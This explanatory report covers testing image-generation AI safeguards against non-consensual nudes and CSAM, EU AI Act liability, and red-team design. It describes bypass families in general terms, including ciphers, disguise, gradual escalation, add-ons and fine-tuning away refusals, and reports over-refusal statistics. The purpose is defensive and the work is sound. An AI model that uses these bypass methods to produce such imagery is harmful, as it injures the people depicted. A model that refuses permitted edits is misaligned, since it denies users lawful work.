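# Testing generative AI safeguards for bypasses and following up reports of misuse

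## Safeguards on generative AI systems and how they fail

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Many can also edit pictures. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all accept a photograph with an instruction in everyday language and return an edited version. Unless something prevents it, such a tool can also produce a realistic nude of a real person who never agreed to one, or sexual images of a child, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from producing such prohibited material. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of using the system that gets it to produce the material anyway.

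The provider is the company or person that puts the system on the market, or into service, under its own name. A deployer, such as a school or an advertising agency with a subscription, uses the system under its own authority. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, whose ban on AI systems that generate such sexual material has applied since 2 December 2026. The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, exclude anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone editing holiday pictures at home is only a user.

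### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained part of the product, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input into an output. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only with further parts, such as a user interface. These parts usually include safeguards and can change the product's behaviour a good deal.

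In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 660 images, half of them unsafe, with nine editing instructions each, and sent all 5,940 pairs to four image editors. Two of the editors used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers ran one on their own machines, and Alibaba hosted the other. The local copy edited every image. The hosted version blocked 1.7% of requests on safe images and 11.8% on unsafe ones, rising to 61.9% for unsafe sexual images. It returned only bare error messages when it blocked a request, so nobody outside Alibaba can tell what caused the blocks, but the difference almost certainly comes from the software around the model rather than the model itself. A tester who examines only the model may therefore learn little about the product people use.

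### One request through a hosted system

A hosted system runs on computers that the provider controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and asks for a version without the clothes. The stages below roughly follow the design in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (a system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards), with an account check added at the start. Other providers arrange the stages differently or leave some out.

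The account check comes before anyone looks at the photograph. It uses information about the customer, perhaps an age, a payment method, a record of past violations and the number of requests that day, to decide whether the account may use the feature and how often. Such a check can fail because it assesses the customer and not the request. A banned user who opens a new account under another name starts with a clean record, and a long-standing customer may still ask for something terrible.

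Next, the input filter checks the instruction and the uploaded photograph, then passes or blocks the request. At OpenAI, a language model first compares the request with the company's policy, and a separate safety model then examines the text and images together before generation starts. The colleague's case is difficult because the photograph is harmless by itself and shows what the user wants only in combination with the instruction. Filters have tended to rely on the words. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini blocked 87.1% of requests with openly harmful instructions and OpenAI's GPT Image blocked 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, the rates fell to 24.2% and 22.4%.

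GPT Image refused every request containing one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of those containing another, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two texts identical scores. The researchers suspect that particular words triggered the refusals. The picture itself affected the filters' decisions most when it was sexual. The study recorded whether the products returned an edited picture, but not what it showed, and both products now have newer versions.

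A request that passes the filter reaches the model. The provider may have removed sexual images from the training data to give the model less to draw on, and may have trained it to refuse certain requests or answer them with something harmless. The model learns to do this from examples, so it may not respond this way to a request that looks unlike them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much training can matter. With prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, 22.0% of the images from the ordinary mode broke policy before any filtering, compared with 6.7% from a "thinking" mode that OpenAI had trained to turn hostile requests into safe ones.

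The output filter then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Clever phrasing helps the user less here, because the picture shows what the words may have hidden. But the picture cannot show whether the person in it consented or is even real, so a filter that must permit some lawful nudity will sometimes have to classify images without enough information. Of the 685 violating images from the ordinary mode, OpenAI's image check flagged 87.3% and its prompt check 77.2%. At least one of the two flagged 96.1%, which left 27 images that neither caught. If the two checks' misses were independent, about 20 images would be expected to get past both, so the checks share some blind spots but not many. This supports using several imperfect safeguards together, which engineers call defence in depth.

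How much each layer of safeguards contributes varies with the subject. For sexual content in the newer Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 89.1% of hostile prompts were blocked, 10.4% produced a harmless picture and 0.52% produced an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. For hate content, most prompts produced a harmless picture. Protection against sexual imagery thus seems to depend unusually heavily on the filters, and a provider that switched them off would lose most of that protection.

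Logging and abuse detection come last. The system records requests and decisions, and software or staff search the record for patterns that no single request reveals, such as one account trying forty versions of the same edit. The provider can then restrict or suspend the account, but by then the user may already have saved the picture and sent it on. The pattern is also harder to detect when someone spreads attempts over several accounts. *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a 2024 guide to preventing child sexual abuse from the non-profit groups Thorn and All Tech Is Human, advises companies to log abuses because they need the record to act against the customers responsible.

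All of these safeguards can also be used against harmful content other than sexual imagery. The safety model that screens ChatGPT's images for nudity also enforces a policy on biological weapons. OpenAI introduced that policy for images after a bioweapons expert judged that some test images from Images 2.0 could help a novice with harmful tasks. For Images 2.5, the company also tested whether the model could answer questions about cyberattacks inside an image, and found it below the threshold for high risk. Methods for testing and repairing safeguards in one of these fields therefore work fairly well in the others, though the harms differ.

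### The cost of blocking too much

Every layer that can block a harmful request can also block a legitimate one, an error called over-refusal. In *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, two of the image generators tested refused to draw a tutorial picture about destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The models that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

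Adding a layer of safeguards to a product can prevent more policy violations but also block more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports that filters alone kept 95.5% of outcomes within policy on a set of adversarial conversations, and that the system complied with 94.1% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first figure to 97.1% and lowered the second to 85.6%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what is at stake. Over-refusal can also affect people trying to reduce harm. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Gemini and GPT Image each refused about a fifth of the requests to blur, obscure or otherwise soften the content of an unsafe picture.

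### Hosted services and open-weight releases

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Of the safeguards above, only those inside the model come with it, and users can remove even those. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a provider can publish filters alongside the weights but that users can trivially disable them. The provider also has no account to check and no central log. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of new examples) until it no longer refuses. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

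Hosted and open-weight models differ just as sharply in how they can be corrected. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version for all users. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes such takedowns as a real barrier to casual misusers.

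Providers of open-weight models therefore gain most from work done before release, especially on the training data. The same survey cites evidence that removing harmful examples from the data can make a model resist later harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. It also notes that the method seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it is unclear whether the ability to draw a nude body counts as broad or narrow. Open weights also have benefits, including outside safety research that a closed service would not permit.

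### No safeguard, a missed request, a bypass

When a system produces prohibited material, the provider cannot tell from the output alone what went wrong. There may have been no safeguard at all. The local copy of Qwen, for example, refused nothing because nothing in or around it was set to refuse. The remedy in such cases is to build the missing safeguard.

A safeguard may instead have existed but missed an ordinary request, in which the user stated plainly what they wanted and tried no tricks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, which deliberately excluded adversarial prompts, Gemini let through 13.1% of the openly harmful instructions on safe pictures and GPT Image let through 18.5%. This kind of failure is probably the most damaging in practice, because anyone can repeat it without skill. To fix it, the provider has to make the existing filter or training more accurate, and should expect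 some extra over-refusal as a result.

A safeguard may also fail because the user bypassed it on purpose. Known methods include writing the request in a cipher or in a language that was rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. Many current models resist most of the published methods, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but people keep finding new ones. A provider must work out what a method has in common with similar ones, since a patch for one exact wording may not block another.

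The line between a missed request and a bypass is blurry. If a user's request fails and a politer version then succeeds, the case could arguably be classed as either. The provider can usually classify such cases sensibly if it has a record of what the user typed, including the failed attempts, but otherwise it has to guess.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Providers look for these failures by red teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. Red teaming finds many failures but cannot find them all, partly because some are rare. If a type of request gets through once in 10,000 tries, a test with 3,000 tries will miss it about three times in four, while a service that receives a million such requests will fail about a hundred times.

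Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier update in the same series, found that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attack success rate of less than 7% per attempt would be enough to produce that result.

The larger problem is that test prompts cover only the misuses testers think of. Users think of others, adjust them after each refusal and share them with each other. Red teaming results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they run. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the risk is low, especially when the team had little time or access. OpenAI therefore limits its figures for Images 2.5 to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the configuration it tested.

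Information from after release fills part of the gap. Some of it comes from misuse that the provider observes in its own logs, and the rest comes from misuse reports, which are notices from outside the provider that its system has produced prohibited material or that a user can get it to. Victims, researchers, journalists and child-protection hotlines may send these reports. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it, and a good report contains one. The provider of a hosted system can use the report to create a new filter that covers every user at once, whereas a correction to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to download the next version.

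## What the EU rule requires of safeguards

Under EU law, a provider can now be liable for a safeguard that is missing or too weak. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate intimate material of a person without consent, and point (bb) bans systems that generate CSAM. On their own, these points would ban almost any capable image generator, since nearly all of them will eventually produce such a picture for some user. A new paragraph 1a therefore narrows the ban, and its wording raises most of the difficult questions about safeguards.

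Nearly all the detail on safeguards is in Recital 12. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the start of the regulation in which the lawmakers explain what they meant. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital cannot override the article. This matters here because Recital 12 and the article on safeguards do not quite match.

### The material the ban covers

Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos, audio and similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The person's consent makes the material lawful, but that consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also cover the particular generation or manipulation, so having posed nude for a photographer does not count as consent to an AI-made nude.

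Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The person's face, voice or body has to be realistic, but the setting can be absurd. A believable nude of a real politician on the moon would count, and a cartoon of the same politician would not.

Editing an existing intimate picture falls under the ban only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT Image blocked fewer than a quarter of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. But the ban does not cover an edit that only adjusts the brightness of a picture of an adult, so failing to block one does not show that a safeguard falls short of the rule.

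Point (bb) takes its definition of CSAM from Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's criminal law on child sexual abuse. Consent is irrelevant, and the child need not be identifiable or real, because lawmakers meant to include wholly synthetic material. The exemption for edits that add no exposure does not apply. The only exception is for people who have a defence under national law, and they can include people who test safeguards.

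### Two routes to an infringement

A provider infringes the ban if it places a system on the market, or puts it into service, with the intended purpose of making prohibited material. Article 3 of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Advertising an app as a way to undress people in photographs is therefore evidence of a prohibited purpose.

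A product of this kind can still be lawful for adults, because point (ba) does not cover material made with valid consent. Under recital 12, the provider of a system meant for intimate material should distribute it with appropriate means of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. For example, an adult performer could order pictures of herself from a service that had verified her identity and recorded her agreement. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli, Alexandersson (2026) objects that the tools can hardly determine whether anyone has consented. That is true of a general image editor, which receives only a photograph. The objection is weaker for a specialised service, because its provider can refuse to make anything until it has evidence of consent.

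The ban also covers providers who don't intend their systems to produce such content. It applies to general image generators and chatbots as well as dedicated "nudifiers", as Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The provider of a general tool is liable if prohibited output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Both conditions must be met, so a system is lawful if it could easily produce nudes but has good safeguards, or if it has no safeguards but cannot produce nudes, such as a logo generator whose model cannot draw bodies.

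The outcome has to result from the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities. These cover practically everything in a finished product, so a provider would struggle to blame a model it had bought from another company. Capability alone is not an infringement, and recital 12 states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing it. Alexandersson finds it remarkable that the EU now regulates a technology's ability to create material as well as the material's distribution. That is a fair point, but for a general tool the ability becomes unlawful only when a provider markets the tool without adequate safeguards.

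Whether misuse is foreseeable depends on what a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Nudifying apps had caused scandals for years before users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes of real people in early 2026, as Köver recounts. A provider that launches a photo editor now can therefore foresee that some users will ask it to undress people.

"Reproducible" is harder to pin down, and neither the article nor the recital defines it. Image generators involve chance, so the same request usually gives a different picture each time, and the word cannot sensibly require an identical file. It more likely means that someone who repeats the method will get prohibited material again, often enough to rule out a fluke. How often is unclear. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, 0.52% of hostile prompts for sexual content led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. If every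 such prompt had the same chance of success, a person who sent 200 of them would get at least one unsafe picture about 65% of the time. One lawyer could call that reproducible, and another could reply that a method which fails 199 times in 200 is hardly a method. (Some of those pictures may also be outside the ban, which covers only identifiable people and children.)

Under paragraph 1a, safeguards must both prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. A provider with a good filter could apparently still fail to comply if it ignored every report of misuse.

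A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making prohibited material, whether the system has poor safeguards or the deployer bypasses good ones. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image editor for lawful work does not breach the ban, even if a nude appears by accident. The ban on use probably does not cover personal, non-professional activity, because paragraph 1a limits it to deployers and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes such activity. Alexandersson, however, writes that anyone who digitally undresses an identifiable person on a home computer without consent directly breaks the EU rule. National criminal law may still apply, and Alexandersson expects prosecutors to rely on it in such cases.

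### What counts as a significant technical modification

The AI Act does not define the phrase, although lawmakers added definitions of smaller companies to Article 3 and rewrote the definition of a safety component. The Act does define "substantial modification", but largely by reference to the conformity checks for high-risk systems, so that definition offers little help with an image editor.

The phrase about significant technical modification also applies to different things in the article and the recital. In paragraph 1a it qualifies the output, so the test is whether the system can produce prohibited material as supplied, without somebody rebuilding it first. Recital 12 applies it to circumvention, so a provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable ways of getting round its safeguards that involve no such modification.

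The recital leaves little room to argue that the phrase covers only what the system can do, and not users who trick its safeguards, because a jailbreak made of words does not modify the system. A provider might make that argument from the article alone, but the article also requires safeguards that take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and attempts to talk a chatbot out of its refusals are easy to foresee.

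A harder case is an open-weight image generator published with a separate filter that users can disable by deleting one line of code. If significance depends on effort, the deletion is insignificant, and the provider has released a system that foreseeably produces nudes. Significance could instead depend on effect, which would make the deletion highly significant because it removes the only safeguard. Effort seems the better reading, because the recital's reference to circumvention would lose much of its purpose if any successful removal of a safeguard counted as significant. But the wording does not settle the question, and a provider of open-weight models has an obvious interest in the reading based on effect.

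### What counts as reasonable and adequate

Under recital 12, preventive measures must be reasonable for the specific AI system. They are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output.

The recital does not define "state of the art", but the term usually means the best methods generally available at the time. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, so a filter that is adequate today may be inadequate in two years. It also depends on what other providers do. OpenAI checks the photograph and the instruction together before generating a picture. If that becomes normal practice, a competitor whose filter only searches the instruction for forbidden words will have trouble arguing that its safeguards are state of the art.

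"Demonstrably" means that the provider needs evidence. A company that bought the best filter on the market but never tested it inside its own product could not show that it had reduced the likelihood of banned material. OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 are an example of usable evidence. With hostile prompts in the ordinary mode, the filters reduced the share of policy-breaking images from 22.0% to about 0.9%, although the test covered the company's whole policy and not just the material in the ban. Recital 12 leaves open whether a reduction to 0.9% would be sufficient.

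The recital also requires the reduction "in each specific case", which could mean each system or each request. Likelihood makes more sense for a system that handles many requests, since a single request either produces the picture or doesn't. An authority will therefore probably assess the system as a whole, though one terrible output could still prompt the assessment.

The article is a little stricter than the recital. It requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, whereas the recital accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The two are compatible if "reliably" has its everyday meaning, which allows for occasional failures. A strict authority could still point out that the article is the binding text.

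The recital gives examples of suitable measures, most of which correspond to stages of a hosted request. They are data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design and output controls, prompt guardrails at run time, content classifiers and filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and notice and action mechanisms (channels through which outsiders report material and the provider responds). Suitable measures "could include" these, so a provider need not adopt all of them. It would be unreasonable to require account checks or a central log from the publisher of an open-weight model. But such a publisher can clean its training data, and this protection seems to survive retraining better than later defences do. An authority could therefore reasonably ask why a publisher had not cleaned its data.

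### Six cases, from a plain request to a retrained model

The cases below concern a general image tool whose provider does not intend it to make prohibited material. A "yes" means the provider's safeguards must deal with the method. If someone succeeds with the method, the provider has not necessarily infringed the rule, since its safeguards may still be adequate overall.

| How the user gets the material | What the user changes | Do the original provider's safeguards have to deal with it? |
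| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | Nothing | Yes |
| Reworded request | Nothing | Yes |
| Conversation in several steps | Nothing | Yes, if the method is foreseeable or known |
| Changed user setting | An option that the provider supplies | Yes |
| Downloaded add-on | The model's behaviour, with a file from someone else | Disputed |
| Retrained model | The model's weights | Usually no |

Plain requests are the easiest case. In December 2025, WIRED reported in *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* that chatbot users were turning photos of fully clothed women into realistic pictures of them in bikinis, apparently without the women's consent in most cases. Some users traded tips under a Reddit post titled "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy". In *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, Mwende (2025) describes the now-deleted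 thread as a hub for exchanging prompts and techniques.

The rule clearly covers this method, because people typed instructions into hosted products whose models they could not alter. Most of the pictures would not be covered, since the ban does not extend to realistic partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, though a bikini small enough to expose the buttocks might be covered. A tester who repeats these prompts therefore has to check what each picture shows. If the prompts sometimes produce a nude, the provider has a legal problem that the bikini pictures alone would not create.

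Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes another set of plain requests that the ban mostly doesn't cover. The Guardian tried several chatbots on simulated portraits and found that they would remove a hijab but sometimes refused to remove a dress. Removing the hijab from a picture of a real woman could hurt her badly, but the recital doesn't list hair among the intimate parts. A provider that wants to block these edits has to do so under its own policy.

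The rule also covers reworded requests. Someone who swaps a blocked word for a euphemism, or presents the request as a costume fitting, has circumvented the safeguard without modifying anything. Such bypasses are easy to foresee because people have already reported them. Köver notes that users can get around OpenAI's and Google's blocks, and links to an October 2026 Ars Technica report on researchers who said that new models from both companies were easy to trick into making nudes.

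A user may ask for small, fairly innocent changes over several messages, so that only the last picture is prohibited. This still involves no technical modification, so whether the rule covers it depends on how foreseeable and reproducible the bypass is. Gradual escalation is familiar, and a provider should expect it. A forty-message dialogue that worked once for one specialist is much harder to anticipate. But the recital covers "known" misuse as well as foreseeable misuse, so the rule can come to cover that dialogue once the provider learns of it, even if the product hasn't changed.

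A setting that the provider supplies, such as a switch that relaxes its filters or an option for adult content, is one of the "user-facing functionalities" in paragraph 1a. The provider designed it and can predict what people will do with it. The same applies to a setting in a programming interface, even though fewer customers will find it. A user who edits the code of downloaded software is closer to the case of the deleted filter discussed above, which is just as open to argument.

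Downloaded add-ons are the most difficult case. A common kind, called a LoRA, is a small file of extra weights that steers an existing image model towards a particular subject or style. Making one takes some training, but using one may take only a download and a menu choice. Whether the user has made a significant change therefore depends on whether significance is judged by effort or by technical change. The user has done almost nothing, but the add-on alters how the model computes its pictures, using training that the original provider never carried out.

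Whether the rule covers a provider when add-ons are involved should probably depend on what the provider contributed. A company that runs a hosted service and chooses which add-ons to offer can fairly be expected to check them. A publisher whose base model cannot draw a convincing nude without someone else's add-on has a good claim to be outside the rule. The regulation is unclear about publishers between these two cases, whose models can already draw nudes but do so badly or sometimes refuse, and whose software is built to accept add-ons.

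The add-on's maker is in a different position from the base model's provider. Alexandersson argues that anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model or makes a LoRA for undressing people becomes the provider of a prohibited AI system, and that sharing the weights on platforms available in the EU is illegal. But Alexandersson concedes it is not self-evident that the ban covers distributing model weights as such. This seems right, because Article 5 bans AI systems, and a model becomes a system only when other parts are added. A file of weights alone may therefore be outside the ban, even though the same file packaged in a working app is covered. That would be an odd result, and a court might well avoid it by looking at what the maker offers the file for.

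Websites that only link to such tools raise a similar problem, because linking to a tool does not obviously place it on the market. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which are pages about a named person that link to AI tools. They recommend that the new rules also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests that they do not think the ban clearly covers these already.

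Retraining a model on new examples is the clearest case of a significant technical modification. The rule then usually covers whoever supplies the retrained system to others, rather than the original provider. Köver reports that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, such as by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a separate new development. This is not explicit in Article 5 or recital 12, but it follows fairly naturally from the Act's definition of a provider when the person releases the modified system under their own name. If they built it to undress people, that purpose alone makes it illegal.

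The original provider's position is weaker if its model could already produce prohibited material before anyone retrained it. The provider cannot use a user's retraining as a defence if a simple request to the original model would have worked. A tester should therefore try an open-weight model exactly as released before trying modified versions.

### A standard without a pass mark

The regulation sets no permitted failure rate, number of attempts or standard set of prompts, so a provider cannot confirm by testing that it has complied. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Alexandersson expects companies to respond by blocking too much, and the evidence on over-refusal makes this plausible. For instance, the refusals that OpenAI added to the filters on GPT-4o's image generator blocked many more permitted requests for a small gain in safety. A company worried about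 a large fine might readily accept that trade-off. Paragraph 1a does not penalise over-refusal, although a provider could argue that a filter that ruins the product is not a "reasonable" measure.

Before lawmakers agreed on the final text, AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, raised a related concern in its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026). It supported a ban but opposed making providers liable for jailbreaks if their safeguards are adequate. It argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never get round a safeguard, and that users openly discuss new bypasses in forums, so a provider liable for every conceivable use would be liable for uses it could not prevent. It wanted the law to exempt systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort, and to hold those who remove a model's safeguards responsible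 for the resulting system. In return, it asked for safeguards as stringent as possible, regular testing, and a way for users to report weaknesses.

The European Union's lawmakers adopted much of this, but AlgorithmWatch's test is how much effort a bypass takes, whereas the regulation's is whether it involves technical modification. If someone spends three days finding the right sequence of messages but modifies nothing, the bypass still counts when an authority assesses the safeguards. The regulation's test is better, at least for hosted systems, because finding a jailbreak may take days but copying one from a forum takes a minute, and most of the harm is likely to come from the people who copy it. AlgorithmWatch's test remains persuasive for a bypass that every new user has to work out afresh.

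The main reply to both concerns is that the standard is relative. A successful jailbreak does not by itself make a provider liable. The provider has to show that its measures are reasonable for its system, in line with the state of the art and effective enough to reduce the likelihood of prohibited output. In recital 14, the lawmakers defend the ban as proportionate partly because it requires no more than this of general tools. A fixed pass mark would also be less precise than it sounds, because failure rates depend heavily on the prompts. With a pass mark of 80%, Gemini would have passed on Yang and colleagues' openly harmful instructions but failed badly on their neutral instructions paired with unsafe pictures.

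A relative standard is weak when every company in an industry has poor safeguards, because those safeguards are then the state of the art. The requirement of a demonstrable reduction is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the word "sufficiently", which has no numerical definition either. Providers can therefore fairly complain that they may learn where the threshold is only when an authority finds them below it.

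European Commission guidelines on how the bans apply may reduce the uncertainty. According to *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission published a draft on 2 December 2026, when the bans took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The wording may change after the consultation, so a provider that designs its safeguards around the draft will need to check them against the final version. The new guidelines will complement those on the older prohibited practices. The Commission describes the older guidelines as non-binding and says that authoritative interpretation is reserved for the Court of Justice of the European Union. If the new guidelines have the same status, a provider that follows them will have a good argument that it complies, but a court may disagree.

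## Designing and running a red-team test

Under the EU regulation, providers are expected to show that their safeguards work, but it prescribes no test, so each provider has to design its own and be ready to justify it. Two sets of government guidance help most. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, covers red-teaming in more detail and addresses CSAM and non-consensual intimate images as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

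Neither document has a 2026 edition. The UK AI Security Institute lists no revision among its research up to September 2026, and NIST's guidance is still a draft. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, shows that the consultation closed in March 2025 and records no final version. Two other NIST drafts cover related subjects but are not much use for a photo editor. One, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. The other, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers "uplift", meaning how far AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do.

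This guidance is voluntary and does not address the EU ban, so following it does not establish compliance. Following it does give a provider a sensible way to explain its testing methods if an authority asks.

### Stating the claim

A red-team test needs a more specific claim than "our editor is safe", which no result could clearly contradict. The UK institute suggests rewriting each prohibition in the company's usage policy as a requirement on the safeguards. For example, "Users may not undress people in photographs" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from undressing people in photographs". The developer then specifies which users the requirement covers and what it assumes about them. For the EU ban, a usable claim might be that an ordinary account holder cannot use version 4.1 of the mobile app to turn a photograph of a clothed, identifiable adult into a realistic picture showing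 intimate parts.

Company policy may forbid more than the ban does, such as bikini edits. One test can cover both, as long as the team counts the results separately.

A claim about "version 4.1" should identify the filters, the settings and the date as well as the model. The two Qwen editors that Yang and colleagues tested used the same model but behaved quite differently, and a provider can change a filter in an afternoon without telling anyone. If the provider has to make an urgent fix during the test, the team should note the time and treat later attempts as a separate test.

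A provider may already have results from a broader test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, distinguishes general tests of whether adversarial prompts can get past a system's safeguards from tests of one kind of misuse. A good result on a general test is weak evidence for the claim above, because different layers may protect against different kinds of content, as they seem to in Images 2.5.

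### Deciding what the attacker can do

NIST advises developers to draw up a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, what steps they would take, how the model would help and what harm would follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses an example based on the UK principles, in which the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate will usually give up much sooner, which might suggest testing a photo editor against an hour or so of effort.

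Others can copy a bypass that took someone days to find, so a test of a photo editor needs two attackers. The "finder" is experienced and has a week and a little money to look for a bypass. The "copier" has a free account and half an hour to try the finder's method, described in a short note, on new photographs. If the copier succeeds, the bypass is probably reproducible in the regulation's sense. If only the finder can make it work, the provider still needs to fix it, but less urgently.

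Both attackers may do anything an ordinary customer could do without modifying the editor. They may type any text, upload any permitted picture, change any available setting and read what other users have posted. The finder may also open several accounts, use another AI system to write requests, or run a script that sends them. The test excludes changing the model's weights, deleting a filter from downloaded code and breaking into the provider's servers. Deleting a filter is legally disputed, however, and deserves a separate test.

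Some cases will be borderline. NIST recommends considering each level of access an attacker might have, from a programming interface to the code and weights, and finding the lowest level at which the team succeeds. This approach suits the EU rule well. If the team fails with an open-weight editor as released but succeeds after installing someone else's add-on, it should report both results and leave the legal interpretation to lawyers.

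A small red team can't put in as many hours as a large user base will. NIST suggests compensating by giving the team extra resources or access, or by making its task easier. The provider could, for instance, tell the team which filters it runs and roughly what they screen for. The team then has to check whether any bypass it finds also works for someone without that information, because the bypass may depend mostly on what the provider disclosed.

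### Building the requests

The set starts with direct requests, which openly state the prohibited result. Ordinary rewordings come next. These are the different ways people ask for the same thing, with slang, misspellings, euphemisms and varying politeness, and aren't really attacks. It helps to have several people of different ages write them, including native speakers of each language, since slang translates badly.

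Finding realistic misuse patterns takes more research. Testers can learn what users have tried from forums, complaints and the provider's own logs. Most known bypasses belong to a few broad families. Some disguise the purpose of the request, perhaps as fiction or professional work. Others spread the request over several edits, or put its meaning where the filter checks less closely, such as in the picture rather than the words. Others rely on persistence, such as repeating an attempt until it succeeds by chance or moving to a new account after a suspension. The test set should cover every family before it includes many variations of any one, because fifty versions of the same disguise test little more than a single idea.

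Testing legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones shows whether the safeguards also block acceptable uses. Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation mentions virtual try-on and medical applications as uses that can be lawful. A test of a photo editor might add swimwear advertising, breastfeeding photographs, pictures of sculptures, and requests to blur or cover a body. The most informative legitimate requests differ from a harmful one in only one respect. If the editor refuses both to change the colour of a swimsuit and to remove it, the filter may be reacting to the swimsuit rather than to the request to undress someone.

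The people who build the filters should not see the whole set of test requests. If they do, they may fix those exact requests but not similar ones, and the next test will then show an improvement that users never experience. NIST similarly advises that capability tests avoid overlap with the training data. Withholding a third of the requests is a reasonable precaution, though the team has to replace any that leak.

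#### Whose photographs?

NIST acknowledges that imitating an attacker realistically may be unethical, and gives non-consensual intimate imagery as an example. A test of a safeguard against undressing people in photographs can't use pictures of colleagues or celebrities who haven't agreed to it. The best solution is to use paid adult models who explicitly consent to the particular edits, because their photographs are real and, with valid consent, any resulting nude is outside the ban on non-consensual material. Employees are a poor choice because they may not feel free to refuse a manager's request for a photograph, and the regulation requires freely given consent.

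Computer-generated faces are cheaper, and the team can use as many as it needs. They are also a proxy, since they don't show an identifiable person, and a filter might treat them differently from ordinary snapshots. NIST says that a proxy task should be at least as easy to achieve as the real one, so that failure on the proxy suggests the real task would fail too. The team can check whether the proxy meets this standard by sending the same requests with both kinds of picture and comparing the refusals.

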